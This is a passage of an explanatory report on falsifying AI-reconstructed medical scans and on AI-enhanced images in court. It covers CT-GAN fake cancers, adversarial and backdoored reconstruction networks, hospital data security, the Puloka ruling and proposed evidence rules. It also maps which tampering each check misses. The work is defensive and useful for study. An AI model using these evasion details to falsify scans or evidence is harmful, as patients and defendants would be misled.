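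| Evidence | Likely to expose | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another MRI sequence | Tampering with one sequence, or a false detail that arose by chance | Tampering with every sequence |
| Repeat scan | Tampering with the first scan only | A false detail caused by unchanged scan settings and the same network |
| Another camera frame | Tampering with one frame | Tampering with the whole video, or a restorer's usual bias |
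| Second method on the original measurements | A perturbation made for one method, a tampered model, or an edited image | Missing information, or tampering before anyone saved the original |

In the comparison of Deep Resolve Boost with standard MRI, other sequences showed that apparent lesions in two patients were false. Each sequence records tissue differently, so another sequence is unlikely to reproduce the same error. However, a detail missing from another sequence may still be real, because some lesions are visible only in some sequences.

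A repeat scan is most informative when it measures something new. In the two-pixel example, measuring the sum again gives no more information about the split between the pixels, but measuring their difference determines it, because a sum of 10 and a difference of 0 can only come from (5, 5). The best repeat for a doubtful MRI detail is therefore a complete scan, or at least one that skips different parts of k-space. An attacker who controls the scanner could alter both scans, and would not need to recalculate a universal perturbation for the second. Repeating a CT scan also exposes the patient to more radiation.

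An examiner can check a detail in a reconstructed face or number plate against a second video frame, which gives a slightly different view with different noise. The examiner should compare the unenhanced frames first, because a program that enhances both may add the same false feature to each. For example, PULSE, which generates sharp faces from low-resolution ones, sometimes gave people the wrong apparent race and could repeat that error across frames. Neighbouring frames are also not fully independent, because video compression often builds one frame from parts of another.

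Reconstructing the image again with a second method is the easiest check because it needs no new data. It exposes a backdoor or a class-wide fault in the first model if the second model does not share it. It may also expose a perturbation made for the first method, although such perturbations often transfer to other methods, especially in CT. If someone has added the trace of a false detail to the data, a good second method will show that detail too. Two networks trained on similar patients may also fill the null space with the same wrong anatomy.

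The source of the measurements therefore matters as much as the choice of method. If the hospital has a copy of the raw data from before the tampering, it can check the image using only the original software. Rerunning a deterministic method on that copy with the same settings should reproduce the stored image almost exactly, and any clear difference means that the data, the software or the finished image has changed.

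## Protecting scan data and software in hospitals

Most attackers would find it easier to falsify a scan by editing the finished image than by perturbing the raw data, because finished images pass through more computers, stay on them longer, and can be edited without knowledge of the reconstruction method. If a hospital protected its finished images well, an attacker might turn to the raw data, because a safeguard that certifies the scanner's output also certifies a false image computed from altered measurements.

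### From the scanner to the viewer

A CT or MRI scanner passes its readings to a reconstruction computer, which is usually part of the scanner installation. A technician runs the examination from a workstation, which sends the finished images to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The PACS stores the images and delivers them to radiologists' viewing software. The machines exchange images in a standard format, DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). Raw data usually stay on the scanner, in the manufacturer's own format, until the scanner deletes them to make room for new examinations.

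| Stage | What an attacker would have to reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The scanner's electronics or its link to the reconstruction computer | Locked rooms, supervised servicing |
| Reconstruction | The computer that holds the raw data, the software and the model's parameters | Restricted accounts, signed software, controlled updates |
| Scanner workstation | Finished images before they leave the scanner room | Restricted accounts, security updates |
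| Network | Images on their way to the archive | Encryption, separate network zones |
| Archive | Stored images of every patient | Access rights, logs, offline backups |
| Viewer | Images on one doctor's computer | Lists of permitted programs, signature checks |

An intruder at the workstation, on its network link or in the archive could alter every scan that passes through. If the intruder reaches only one doctor's viewing computer, only the scans opened there are at risk, and the archive still holds the unaltered versions, so opening a scan on another computer would expose the change.

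*Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) cites studies from 2015 to 2020 that each found hundreds of image archives accessible from the internet, and the numbers rose over time. Even an archive without its own internet connection is usually linked to the hospital's internal network, so that doctors can view scans from other departments. Staff are also a risk, and until 2004 the DICOM standard had no way for a workstation to send the archive the identity of the user requesting an image.

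### Cancers added to and removed from CT scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that edited scans can deceive doctors. The program takes a small cube of lung tissue from a finished CT scan, blanks out the centre, and uses a GAN to fill the gap so that it matches the surrounding anatomy. One version, trained on large nodules, adds them to scans, while the other, trained on tiny benign nodules, replaces large ones with healthy-looking tissue. The training scans came from a free public collection.

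Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 complete scans without knowing that some were false. The researchers also tested a program that had won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

| Type of scan | Wrong diagnoses by radiologists | Wrong diagnoses by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30 scans) | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed (30 scans) | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
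| Real cancer (10 scans) | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| No cancer (10 scans) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

The paper's text reports a 95.8% success rate for removing cancers, but its per-patient counts for the radiologists give 90%. The radiologists thought that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up.

In a second trial, the radiologists knew about the attack and looked for signs of it in 20 more scans. The attack still succeeded for 70% of added cancers and 90% of removed ones, according to the results section (the introduction gives 60% and 87%). One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several additions, so training might help. But the radiologists mistook some genuine scans for altered ones and had little confidence in their answers. This trial included only five scans of each type, so its percentages are rough.

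Cruder editing did not work as well. When the researchers pasted real nodules into ten healthy scans, one radiologist recognised all ten as false but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong noise pattern.

The radiologists judged the scans without meeting the patients. In practice, a biopsy might reveal that an added cancer was false before anyone treated it, but the patient would already have gone through fear and months of follow-up scans. A cancer removed from the image would not prompt a biopsy at all.

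With the hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an intruder could reach scans in a working hospital. They intercepted a CT scan of a medical dummy on its way to the archive. The scanner sent the images over the network twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted but was still readable. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because it was not common practice. The test covered one hospital in 2019, but the supplier's answer suggests that the hospital was not unusual.

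### Synthetic X-rays

A more recent test included fully synthetic X-rays. The study, led by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, was published in *Radiology* in March 2026. Seventeen radiologists from six countries read 264 images, half of them synthetic (Iversen, 2026, *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds*). OpenAI's GPT-4o made some of the fakes, and RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays, made the others.

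ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that only seven of 17 radiologists noticed the fake X-rays before being told about them. Once told, they distinguished real images from GPT-4o's with 75% accuracy and from RoentGen's with 70%, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o itself reached 85% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. More experienced radiologists did no better. The fakes were also clinically convincing, since the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*.

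Accuracy of 75% is too low for routine screening. In a batch of 10,000 X-rays containing one fake, radiologists who were equally accurate on real and fake images would reject about 2,500 genuine X-rays and still have a one in four chance of missing the fake. Updates to the image generators may also remove clues such as uniform grain and unnatural soft tissue (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

A wholly synthetic X-ray does not show any particular person's anatomy, so comparing it with the patient's earlier X-rays could expose it. A scan edited by CT-GAN poses a different threat because it keeps the patient's own ribs, heart and blood vessels.

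### Altering raw data or editing the image

CT-GAN put a convincing fake cancer in a chosen place and deceived radiologists almost every time. Attacks on raw data have not yet shown comparable control over what a doctor sees. No radiologist read the CT scans in which Gandikota and colleagues altered lung nodules, and Buğday and colleagues' attack on MRI often distorted much more than its target.

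| | Perturbing the raw data | Editing the finished image |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Inside the scanner or the reconstruction computer | Workstation, network, archive, viewer or a disc the patient carries |
| Knowledge of the method | Scan geometry and raw format, and often the network's parameters | None |
| Timing | After the measurement and before reconstruction, often within minutes | Any time before the diagnosis, or later for a fraudulent claim |
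| Traces | Image matches the altered data, and the scanner handles it as normal | Noise may look wrong, and a signature made earlier no longer matches |
| Reconstructing again from the stored raw data | Same method repeats the false image; another method may not | Shows the true image |

An attacker who perturbs raw scan data may not need the reconstruction network's parameters, because perturbations often transfer between CT methods. A universal perturbation can also be computed before the scan. The need for access is a greater obstacle. Anyone who controls the reconstruction computer can usually edit the images it produces as well, so perturbing the measurements gives them little benefit beyond making the tampering harder to detect.

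Altering raw scan data, rather than the finished image, could help an attacker avoid detection if the hospital signed images as soon as the scanner made them, or if an auditor planned to reconstruct them again. An attacker could also alter raw data without going near a scanner if the files were sent elsewhere, for instance to an outside reconstruction service or to a clinical trial that collects them from several sites.

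An attacker who can alter the measurements could add the full signal of a false lesion to them, without exploiting an unstable reconstruction method. An adversarial perturbation is useful mainly when the change to the measurements must be too small to notice.

Traces of editing are also less reliable than they may appear from the table. Mirsky and colleagues found that a forensic technique that detects edits from a camera's characteristic noise did not work on their altered scans without adaptation. CT reconstruction changes the noise, so a tool made for photographs does not detect the pattern.

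### Motives and known cases

Mirsky and colleagues describe many reasons to falsify a scan. A person could add a small brain haemorrhage or a spinal fracture to their own scan to claim insurance money. A company could falsify its own trial results or sabotage a competitor's. Someone could remove a tumour from a patient's scan to harm the patient, or add one to a politician's scan to make the politician withdraw from an election. An extortionist could alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones.

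Money is probably the most common of these motives. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3% to 15% of the $3.3 trillion that the United States spends on healthcare each year, or roughly $100 billion to $500 billion. They point out that some insurers and doctors earn more when a patient has a particular diagnosis, and that companies benefit from trial images that favour their product. The incentive therefore exists, but most healthcare fraud doesn't require altering a scan, because submitting a false bill is much simpler.

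The attacker's motive also affects which method they choose. An edited copy of the image is enough for an insurance claim unless the insurer asks the hospital for the original. Falsified trial results may have to pass an audit of the raw data, so altering the measurements or biasing the reconstruction model is more useful there.

The published experiments on adversarial reconstruction document no attack on a real patient's scan, and the motives that Mirsky and colleagues list are hypothetical. Extortion against imaging providers is well documented, but it takes more ordinary forms, such as ransomware. Digital Health Insights reports that Mt. Baker Imaging and Northwest Radiologists agreed in April 2026 to a proposed $3.3 million settlement over a January 2025 ransomware breach. The claims concerned exposed patient records, not altered images. Criminals who can already make money by locking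 or leaking files have little reason to attempt something as complicated as falsifying a reconstruction.

### Encryption and signatures

TLS, the protocol that also secures websites, encrypts scans in transit so that outsiders can't read them, and it reveals any change made on the way. DICOM has included rules for using TLS since 2000. A hospital whose older scanners don't support it can place a gateway next to them that accepts ordinary DICOM traffic and forwards it over TLS. MedCrypt's *Why Secure DICOM Is Poorly Accepted* attributes the slow uptake partly to a belief that encryption delays urgent images, although MedCrypt has a commercial interest because it sells security products. The hospital in the 2019 test had a TLS connection that did not hide the images, so administrators need to check the traffic as well as the settings.

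TLS protects an image only while it travels between machines, but a digital signature stays with the file. The signing software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any pixel changes, and encrypts it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that the image has not changed. Under the current standard, DICOM (2026), a technician or physician who approves an image can request a signature, which serves as a lifetime check that the pixels are the ones they saw. An archive can also sign a list of all the images in an examination so that nobody can add or delete one unnoticed (DICOM, 2024).

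Hospitals seem to make little use of digital signatures. Mirsky and colleagues had not seen them in use in any PACS by 2019, although some suppliers offered them. Wide adoption since then seems unlikely, because the signature rules are many years old and require a certificate format that most current systems no longer support, according to *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues from the DICOM security group. The draft proposes eight new sets of rules with modern algorithms.

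The standard still permits SHA-1, an outdated hash function, but the lack of use of digital signatures is a bigger problem. The known attacks on SHA-1 let someone prepare two files with the same hash, but not alter an image that a hospital has already signed without changing its hash.

Scans must be signed early. If the archive signs a scan on arrival, it also certifies any edit already made on the workstation or the network. Having the scanner sign each image immediately closes that gap, but the scanner will still sign a false image produced from perturbed raw data. Only signing the measurements themselves, as close to the detector as possible, would help against perturbed data. Signatures also offer no protection unless the viewing software checks them.

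### Raw data and access logs

Raw data are the best evidence against an edited image or a tampered model, but they take up a lot of space. Suppose a knee scan has 36 slices and 15 coils, with 640 × 368 readings per coil and slice. At eight bytes per reading, the raw data need about 1 gigabyte. The finished images, at 320 × 320 pixels and two bytes per pixel, need about 7 megabytes. Keeping the raw data along with the images would therefore take about 140 times as much storage as keeping the images alone.

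A hospital could instead keep raw data for a few weeks, or for longer when a scan led to surgery or belongs to a trial. It could also hash every raw file and store the hashes on a separate computer. Each hash takes a few dozen bytes and would show whether a copy found later matches the file that was hashed. But the data can't be recovered from a hash, and a hash made after an attack would only match the altered version.

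Logs record who opened, changed or sent a scan. DICOM defines a common format for these records, so an archive and a scanner from different manufacturers can report to the same server. Eichelberg and colleagues warn that this server is an attractive target. The logs can also miss tampering. If someone alters a scan on the network, the archive records a normal arrival, and if viewing software alters what the doctor sees, the archive records that a doctor opened a file. Comparing an image's hash at the scanner with its hash at the viewer would reveal both changes.

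### Model files and updates

The file containing a reconstruction network's trained parameters also needs protection. The manufacturer can sign this file, and the scanner can refuse to load any version whose signature does not match. This stops someone in the hospital or on an update server from substituting a different network, but it does not detect a backdoor that was already in the network when the manufacturer signed it. To detect such a backdoor, the manufacturer needs records of where its training data and any pretrained components came from.

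Even genuine updates need similar care, because a retrained network can handle some anatomy differently from its predecessor. Before using a new version on patients, the hospital or the manufacturer can run both versions on the same stored raw data and have a radiologist examine the largest differences. Recording the version with every image and keeping the old software also helps. Otherwise, nobody can repeat an old reconstruction exactly, and a difference between the stored image and a new one might only reflect the update.

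### Duties in the United States

US manufacturers have had a legal duty to secure connected medical devices since Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, which includes most modern scanners and archives. To apply to sell such a device, a manufacturer must submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities found later. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. According to Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance*, the FDA can put an application on hold if it lacks this information.

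The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these duties. This version dates from February 3, 2026 and replaced one from June 2025. It recommends controls for code and data integrity, logging and software updates, and it treats hospital networks and update servers as part of the system that a manufacturer should consider. The recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers can comply with the law in other ways.

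These controls limit who can change the data or the software, but not how strongly a reconstruction network reacts to a change. A manufacturer could therefore follow all of them and still sell an unstable method.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider information security when developing software, and to specify minimum protections against unauthorised access. Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more directly relevant to attacks on reconstruction. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to make a model fail.

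Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the starting date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Commission must publish guidelines by August 1, 2027 on meeting both the AI Act and the product rules without duplicating work. Systems already on the market before the 2028 date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. Hospitals keep scanners for many years, so many reconstruction networks could remain in use without ever having to comply with Article 15.

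The amendment may also leave room for argument about which networks count as high-risk. Software sold as a medical device in its own right is high-risk if it needs an outside assessment before sale. A network built into a scanner may have to be a "safety component" to count as high-risk, and the new text excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation. A manufacturer might argue that this exclusion covers its network because the network only makes scans faster.

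A separate reform could remove the duty before it takes effect. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of regulated products. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would not apply to them unless the Commission later added specific ones. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

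The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such assessments, but the gap it describes is real for reconstruction software, because general security rules do not mention inputs designed to mislead a model. The full European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and the Council of member states also has to agree. Until both approve the changes, manufacturers have to plan for August 2028.

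## Handling enhanced images as evidence

Forensic examiners cannot record a crime again the way a hospital can often repeat a doubtful scan, so they keep the original recording unaltered and must be able to explain every enhanced version. In the leading US ruling on AI enhancement, a judge in Washington State excluded an enhanced video, mainly because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the software used to make it. Careful handling protects well against details that a restoration model invents, but less well against changes someone made to the recording before the police collected it.

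### Traceable adjustments and generated detail

Some adjustments calculate every new pixel from the recorded ones with a published formula. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 100 and 140, and an examiner enlarges the picture, adding three pixels between them. Linear interpolation gives the new pixels values of 110, 120 and 130, and any other examiner using it will get the same numbers. A generative network might instead give the middle pixel a value of 40, because dark lines such as eyelashes are common at that position in its training faces.

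*When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, separates traceable adjustments (brightness and contrast changes and simple enlargement) from GANs and diffusion models. Traceable adjustments can still mislead. Strong contrast, for example, may make a shadow look like a moustache, but the opposing party can see exactly how that happened and undo it.

The boundary is less clear for networks like RRDB, which are trained only to minimize pixel error. They probably add less invented detail, but nobody can trace a pixel to a simple rule. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for US forensic examiners, has warned that machine learning makes it "challenging to identify what processes were applied to the imagery" (quoted in Resch).

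Resch also objects that the same AI tool can give different results on the same video. This is true of stochastic methods, but another examiner could repeat a GFPGAN restoration almost exactly and get the same wrong face. An examiner needs a repeatable method, but repeating it does not show that the result is accurate.

Examiners have to keep the original because enhancement can remove information as well as add it, and because the other side may want to try a different method. Resch notes that if the police overwrite the original, the defence can argue that they destroyed evidence. Under the Home Office's *Digital Imaging Procedure* (2007), British police are to preserve a master copy, process only working copies and keep an audit trail.

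### False details in police photographs

In September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph on Facebook of a stolen Fender bass guitar they had recovered, worth NZ$4,299. A staff member had used AI to improve the focus, and the tool added the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, to the headstock. Members of the public noticed that the picture did not match the price. Police deleted the post and said that the edit "goes against police processes", according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026). That article was written by AI and credits the original reporting to RNZ, the public broadcaster, but Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook* also reported the admission.

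The logo did no lasting harm because officers had identified the bass by its serial number. If the case had depended on the photograph, a defence lawyer could have argued that the recovered bass was not the stolen one. New Zealand police policy requires staff to label AI-generated output and name the tool, unless there is an operational reason not to. With a label, readers would have known that AI was used, but not that the logo was false.

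In the same week, the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, stopped using AI to enhance photographs of suspects. Weston (2026), in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance*, reports that the sheriff's office had withdrawn an AI-altered image it had posted to help identify people connected with a break-in at a motor speedway. The withdrawal is weaker evidence of error than a visibly wrong logo, because it does not establish that any detail was false. But an error in a face could do more harm. If an enhanced face has the wrong nose or hairline, the public may report an innocent person who resembles it, and the real suspect's neighbours may not recognise him.

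In an earlier case, an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, not to enhance it (The Star, *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook*, 2025). The chatbot also garbled the writing on the packaging and obscured or removed some of the items. When people questioned the picture, the department's leaders assumed the gibberish was actually printed on the packaging. They saw the changes only after the officer showed them the original photograph, according to Police1, a news site for police officers.

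### State of Washington v. Puloka

Joshua Puloka was charged with three murders after a shooting in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone, and the unaltered video was already in evidence. The defence wanted to show the jury a version enhanced with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro. The defence's expert, a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training, testified that the Topaz software could "intelligently scale up the video" and add sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He admitted he did not know what videos the developers had trained it on, or whether it used generative AI.

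The prosecution called a certified forensic video analyst, who testified that the enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that the software had both added and removed information. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that he also found altered shapes and colours. He said that no forensic video expert had reviewed the method.

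The number of added pixels is the weakest of these objections. If a picture has 16 times as many pixels, about 94% of them are new, but a conventional enlargement to the same size creates just as many. The source of the new values matters more. Conventional software computes them from the recorded pixels alone, whereas a generative program also relies on what it learned from other videos. The removed information and altered shapes are better evidence that the enhanced version misrepresented the recording.

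Washington courts use the Frye test, which comes from a 1923 case and admits a new scientific method only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Much therefore depended on which community the judge considered relevant. Video producers routinely use enhancement software, but they use it to make pictures look good, not to show a jury what happened. The judge ruled on March 29, 2024 that the relevant community was forensic video analysis. The decision would probably have been harder for a published model that computer scientists had tested widely, although their tests seldom use real casework.

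According to the evidence presented, forensic video analysts had not peer-reviewed the Topaz software, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The judge also found that the video failed the state's requirement that expert evidence be reliable and helpful, and that the risk of misleading the jury and of a "trial within a trial" about the software substantially outweighed any value the video had. The judge said the video used opaque methods to represent "what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".

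The trial went ahead with the original video. A jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole in June. Resch, writing in late 2025, knew of no published US decision that had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence, and no appellate court had reversed the ruling. But the ruling came from one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it. Several of the objections concerned a secret commercial product and an expert who could not explain it. A better-qualified expert with an open model could answer those objections, but would still have to show that the new details were real.

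### Admissibility of enhanced images

Most US courts, including all federal ones, have replaced Frye with the test from Daubert v. Merrell Dow, a 1993 Supreme Court case. The test keeps general acceptance as one factor and adds four others: whether experts have tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether it has a known error rate, and whether standards control its use. Judges can weigh these factors flexibly. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

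The need for an error rate is a serious obstacle to using a generative face restorer's output as evidence. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested enlarged faces and found very different results for different methods and training data, so an expert can't quote one error rate for "AI enhancement". The expert would need a rate for the same model on similar faces with similar blur, but matching test images are rarely available for a blurred crime video.

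SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (version 1.0, November 2025) helps examiners prepare for such challenges. It lists certification, laboratory accreditation, publications, training and professional reputation as grounds on which a court may accept someone as an expert. The defence's videographer in Puloka would have had little to cite on most of these grounds.

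The document is much less useful for generative enhancement, which it does not mention. It defines enhancement as any deliberate change meant to make a picture, or part of it, look better, which covers both a contrast change and an invented face. It refers examiners to SWGDE's 2015 *Image Processing Guidelines* for technique, but these predate today's generative restorers. The three academic works it cites in support of enhancement date from 2007 to 2015, and the newest is about detecting forgeries. An examiner could use this material to defend a traditional adjustment, but not to establish that experts accept generative restoration.

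The court decisions it lists also involve older kinds of enhancement. In United States v. Fisher (2022), a federal court in Montana admitted enhanced stills as duplicates because an electronic process had made them and they accurately reproduced the original. In Commonwealth v. Auker (1996), a Pennsylvania court accepted a Chevrolet representative's identification of a vehicle's make and model from enhanced images.

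US courts normally admit duplicates on the same terms as originals, so it matters whether an enhanced image counts as a duplicate. Resch argues that a generative enhancement cannot, because it does not accurately reproduce what the camera recorded. The party offering it would then have to justify it as expert evidence or as a fair illustration. This argument is consistent with Fisher, where the judge allowed the stills because they remained accurate. It also lets the defence challenge the enhanced version while accepting the original video.

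### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies, but a police officer with no technical knowledge could press a button and present the result. To close this gap, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. That version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments.

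The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule for now. Judge Furman, the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. The committee has since redrafted the rule to cover only products of artificial intelligence. The new draft normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although other proof may be enough in exceptional circumstances. It also requires notice to the other side.

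The Advisory Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

The draft does not name enhanced images, but it would probably cover some of them. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and a restoration model predicts missing pixels. It is less clear whether an enhanced image would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. A witness who claimed to know the shape of a nose hidden in a 32-pixel blur would be giving an opinion that needs expertise, so an enhanced face offered to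 prove that shape should count as expert testimony too. A party could reply that it is offering a clearer photograph, not an opinion. However, the committee's own example of facial recognition, presented by someone who merely "pressed the button", supports the broader reading that would cover the enhanced face.

Rule 707 would not have applied in Puloka, because an expert testified and because the federal rules do not govern state courts. However, states often copy those rules, and the proposed committee note lists considerations that would be useful to any judge assessing a restorer: whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced or audited, and whether independent experts have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system works, its users may still be able to rely on validation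 studies that show a low error rate.

A second draft, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to present evidence of this. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft could apply to an undisclosed enhancement, such as one that adds a logo to a photograph. It fits adversarial perturbations less well, because an attacker can compute them with gradient steps, without generative AI. The committee does not think an amendment is needed yet. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 respondents had dealt with a deepfake issue.

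### Police tools under the EU AI Act

The high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU's AI Act include evaluating the reliability of evidence and identifying people remotely from their faces. The Act does not list image enhancement among high-risk police uses. A program that estimates whether a photograph is genuine would therefore normally be high-risk, but one that only sharpens the photograph probably would not. A restoration program built into a face recognition system could fall under the rules as part of that system.

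Developers of high-risk tools will have to provide automatic logging and appropriate protection against manipulated inputs, and police will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs would help an examiner reconstruct what happened to an image. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that July postponed them to December 2027.

Article 50 of the Act separately requires developers of systems that generate synthetic images to mark the output so that other software can recognise it. It exempts standard editing tools, changes that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, and systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations. A consumer product that changes the brand of a guitar alters the picture's meaning, so it could hardly rely on the second exemption. An authorised police tool might not have to mark its output at all. The mark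 shows only that AI processed the image, so an examiner still has to find out which details changed.

### A procedure for enhanced images

Resch's list of documents to request, together with the objections in Puloka, suggests how an examiner could handle an enhanced image:

1. Copy the recording in its original format, with its metadata, directly from the device if possible. Compute a hash at once and store it separately.
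2. Work only on a copy, and make a conventional enlargement before trying anything else.
3. Record the software, its exact version, every setting and the order of the steps. For a trained model, also record a hash of the parameter file and any random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices.
4. Have a second examiner repeat the process on another computer.
5. Compare the result with the original and with the conventional enlargement.
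6. Give the other side the original, the records and every version produced, including rejected ones.

The rejected versions matter because a user can keep running a stochastic restorer until it produces a convenient face. If a scar appears in 5% of its outputs, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will show it. A jury that sees only that picture would think the evidence for the scar is much stronger than it is. Resch therefore advises lawyers to ask whether the examiner made several attempts and why they chose the one presented.

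The two comparisons in step 5 find different errors. Shrinking the enhanced picture back to its original size reveals details that contradict the recording, and would probably have exposed missing items in the Westbrook photograph. But suppose a recorded pixel has a value of 100 and a fourfold enlargement replaces it with 16 pixels, eight at 60 and eight at 140. Their average is still 100, so the shrunken picture matches the recording even though the model has added a strong edge. Subtracting a conventional enlargement, in which all 16 pixels are close to 100, shows the edge. The examiner then knows that the edge came from the model, but not whether it was there in the real scene.

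Someone who receives a video without these records can look for visible signs of generative enhancement. Resch mentions waxy skin, tattoos that change shape from frame to frame, and glasses that merge with the face. A video without these signs may still have been enhanced.

### The procedure under attack

| Source of the false detail | Steps that may expose it | Steps that miss it |
|---|---|---|
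| Perturbation added before seizure | Comparison with a conventional enlargement | Hash and repeated run |
| Perturbation added after the original was hashed | Hash | Repeated run on the altered copy |
| Backdoor or class-wide fault in the model | Comparison with a conventional enlargement, or a run with an unrelated model | Hash of the recording, and a repeated run with the same model |
| Edit to the enhanced picture | Repeated run from the original | Hash of the original |
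| Restoration error with no attacker | Comparison with a conventional enlargement | Hash and repeated run |

A perturbation added before seizure is the hardest of these to prove. The hash will match the altered file, and a second examiner who starts from that file will reconstruct the same false face. The attacker might be the camera's owner or anyone else who handled the footage before investigators received it. Copying the video directly from the recorder instead of accepting an emailed file reduces the opportunity for tampering, and a second camera may provide an independent view.

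An examiner can also resize the photograph very slightly and enhance it again. Slight resizing weakened the attacks by Choi and colleagues. If the enhanced face changes from male to female, it is unreliable whether or not anyone tampered with the file. A stable result does not rule out tampering, because an attacker who expects the test can try to design a perturbation that still works after resizing.

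To detect a tampered model, the second examiner needs to obtain the software independently. If someone replaced the parameter file on the first computer, its hash will differ from the hash of the developer's copy. If the developer distributed a backdoored model, the two copies will match and both examiners will see the same error. A model trained on different data might not make that error, but if the two models disagree, the examiners can't tell from the disagreement which one is right.

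A court that relies only on the original and a conventional enlargement avoids most of these problems. Ohayon and colleagues' attack added make-up to GFPGAN's faces, but the make-up was not visible in the small photographs, so a conventional enlargement would not have shown it. But the court gives up whatever a generative model might have recovered correctly, and a face 32 pixels wide may remain impossible to identify. Excluding the enhanced version also does not help if an attacker has visibly altered the recording itself, for example by changing a digit on a number plate.

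Detectives may still want to use enhancement to find leads, since some models improve face recognition on real camera footage. They would need other evidence against anyone they find this way. They should also show witnesses the unenhanced picture first, because a witness who has studied a sharp but false face may later remember that face instead of the one they saw.
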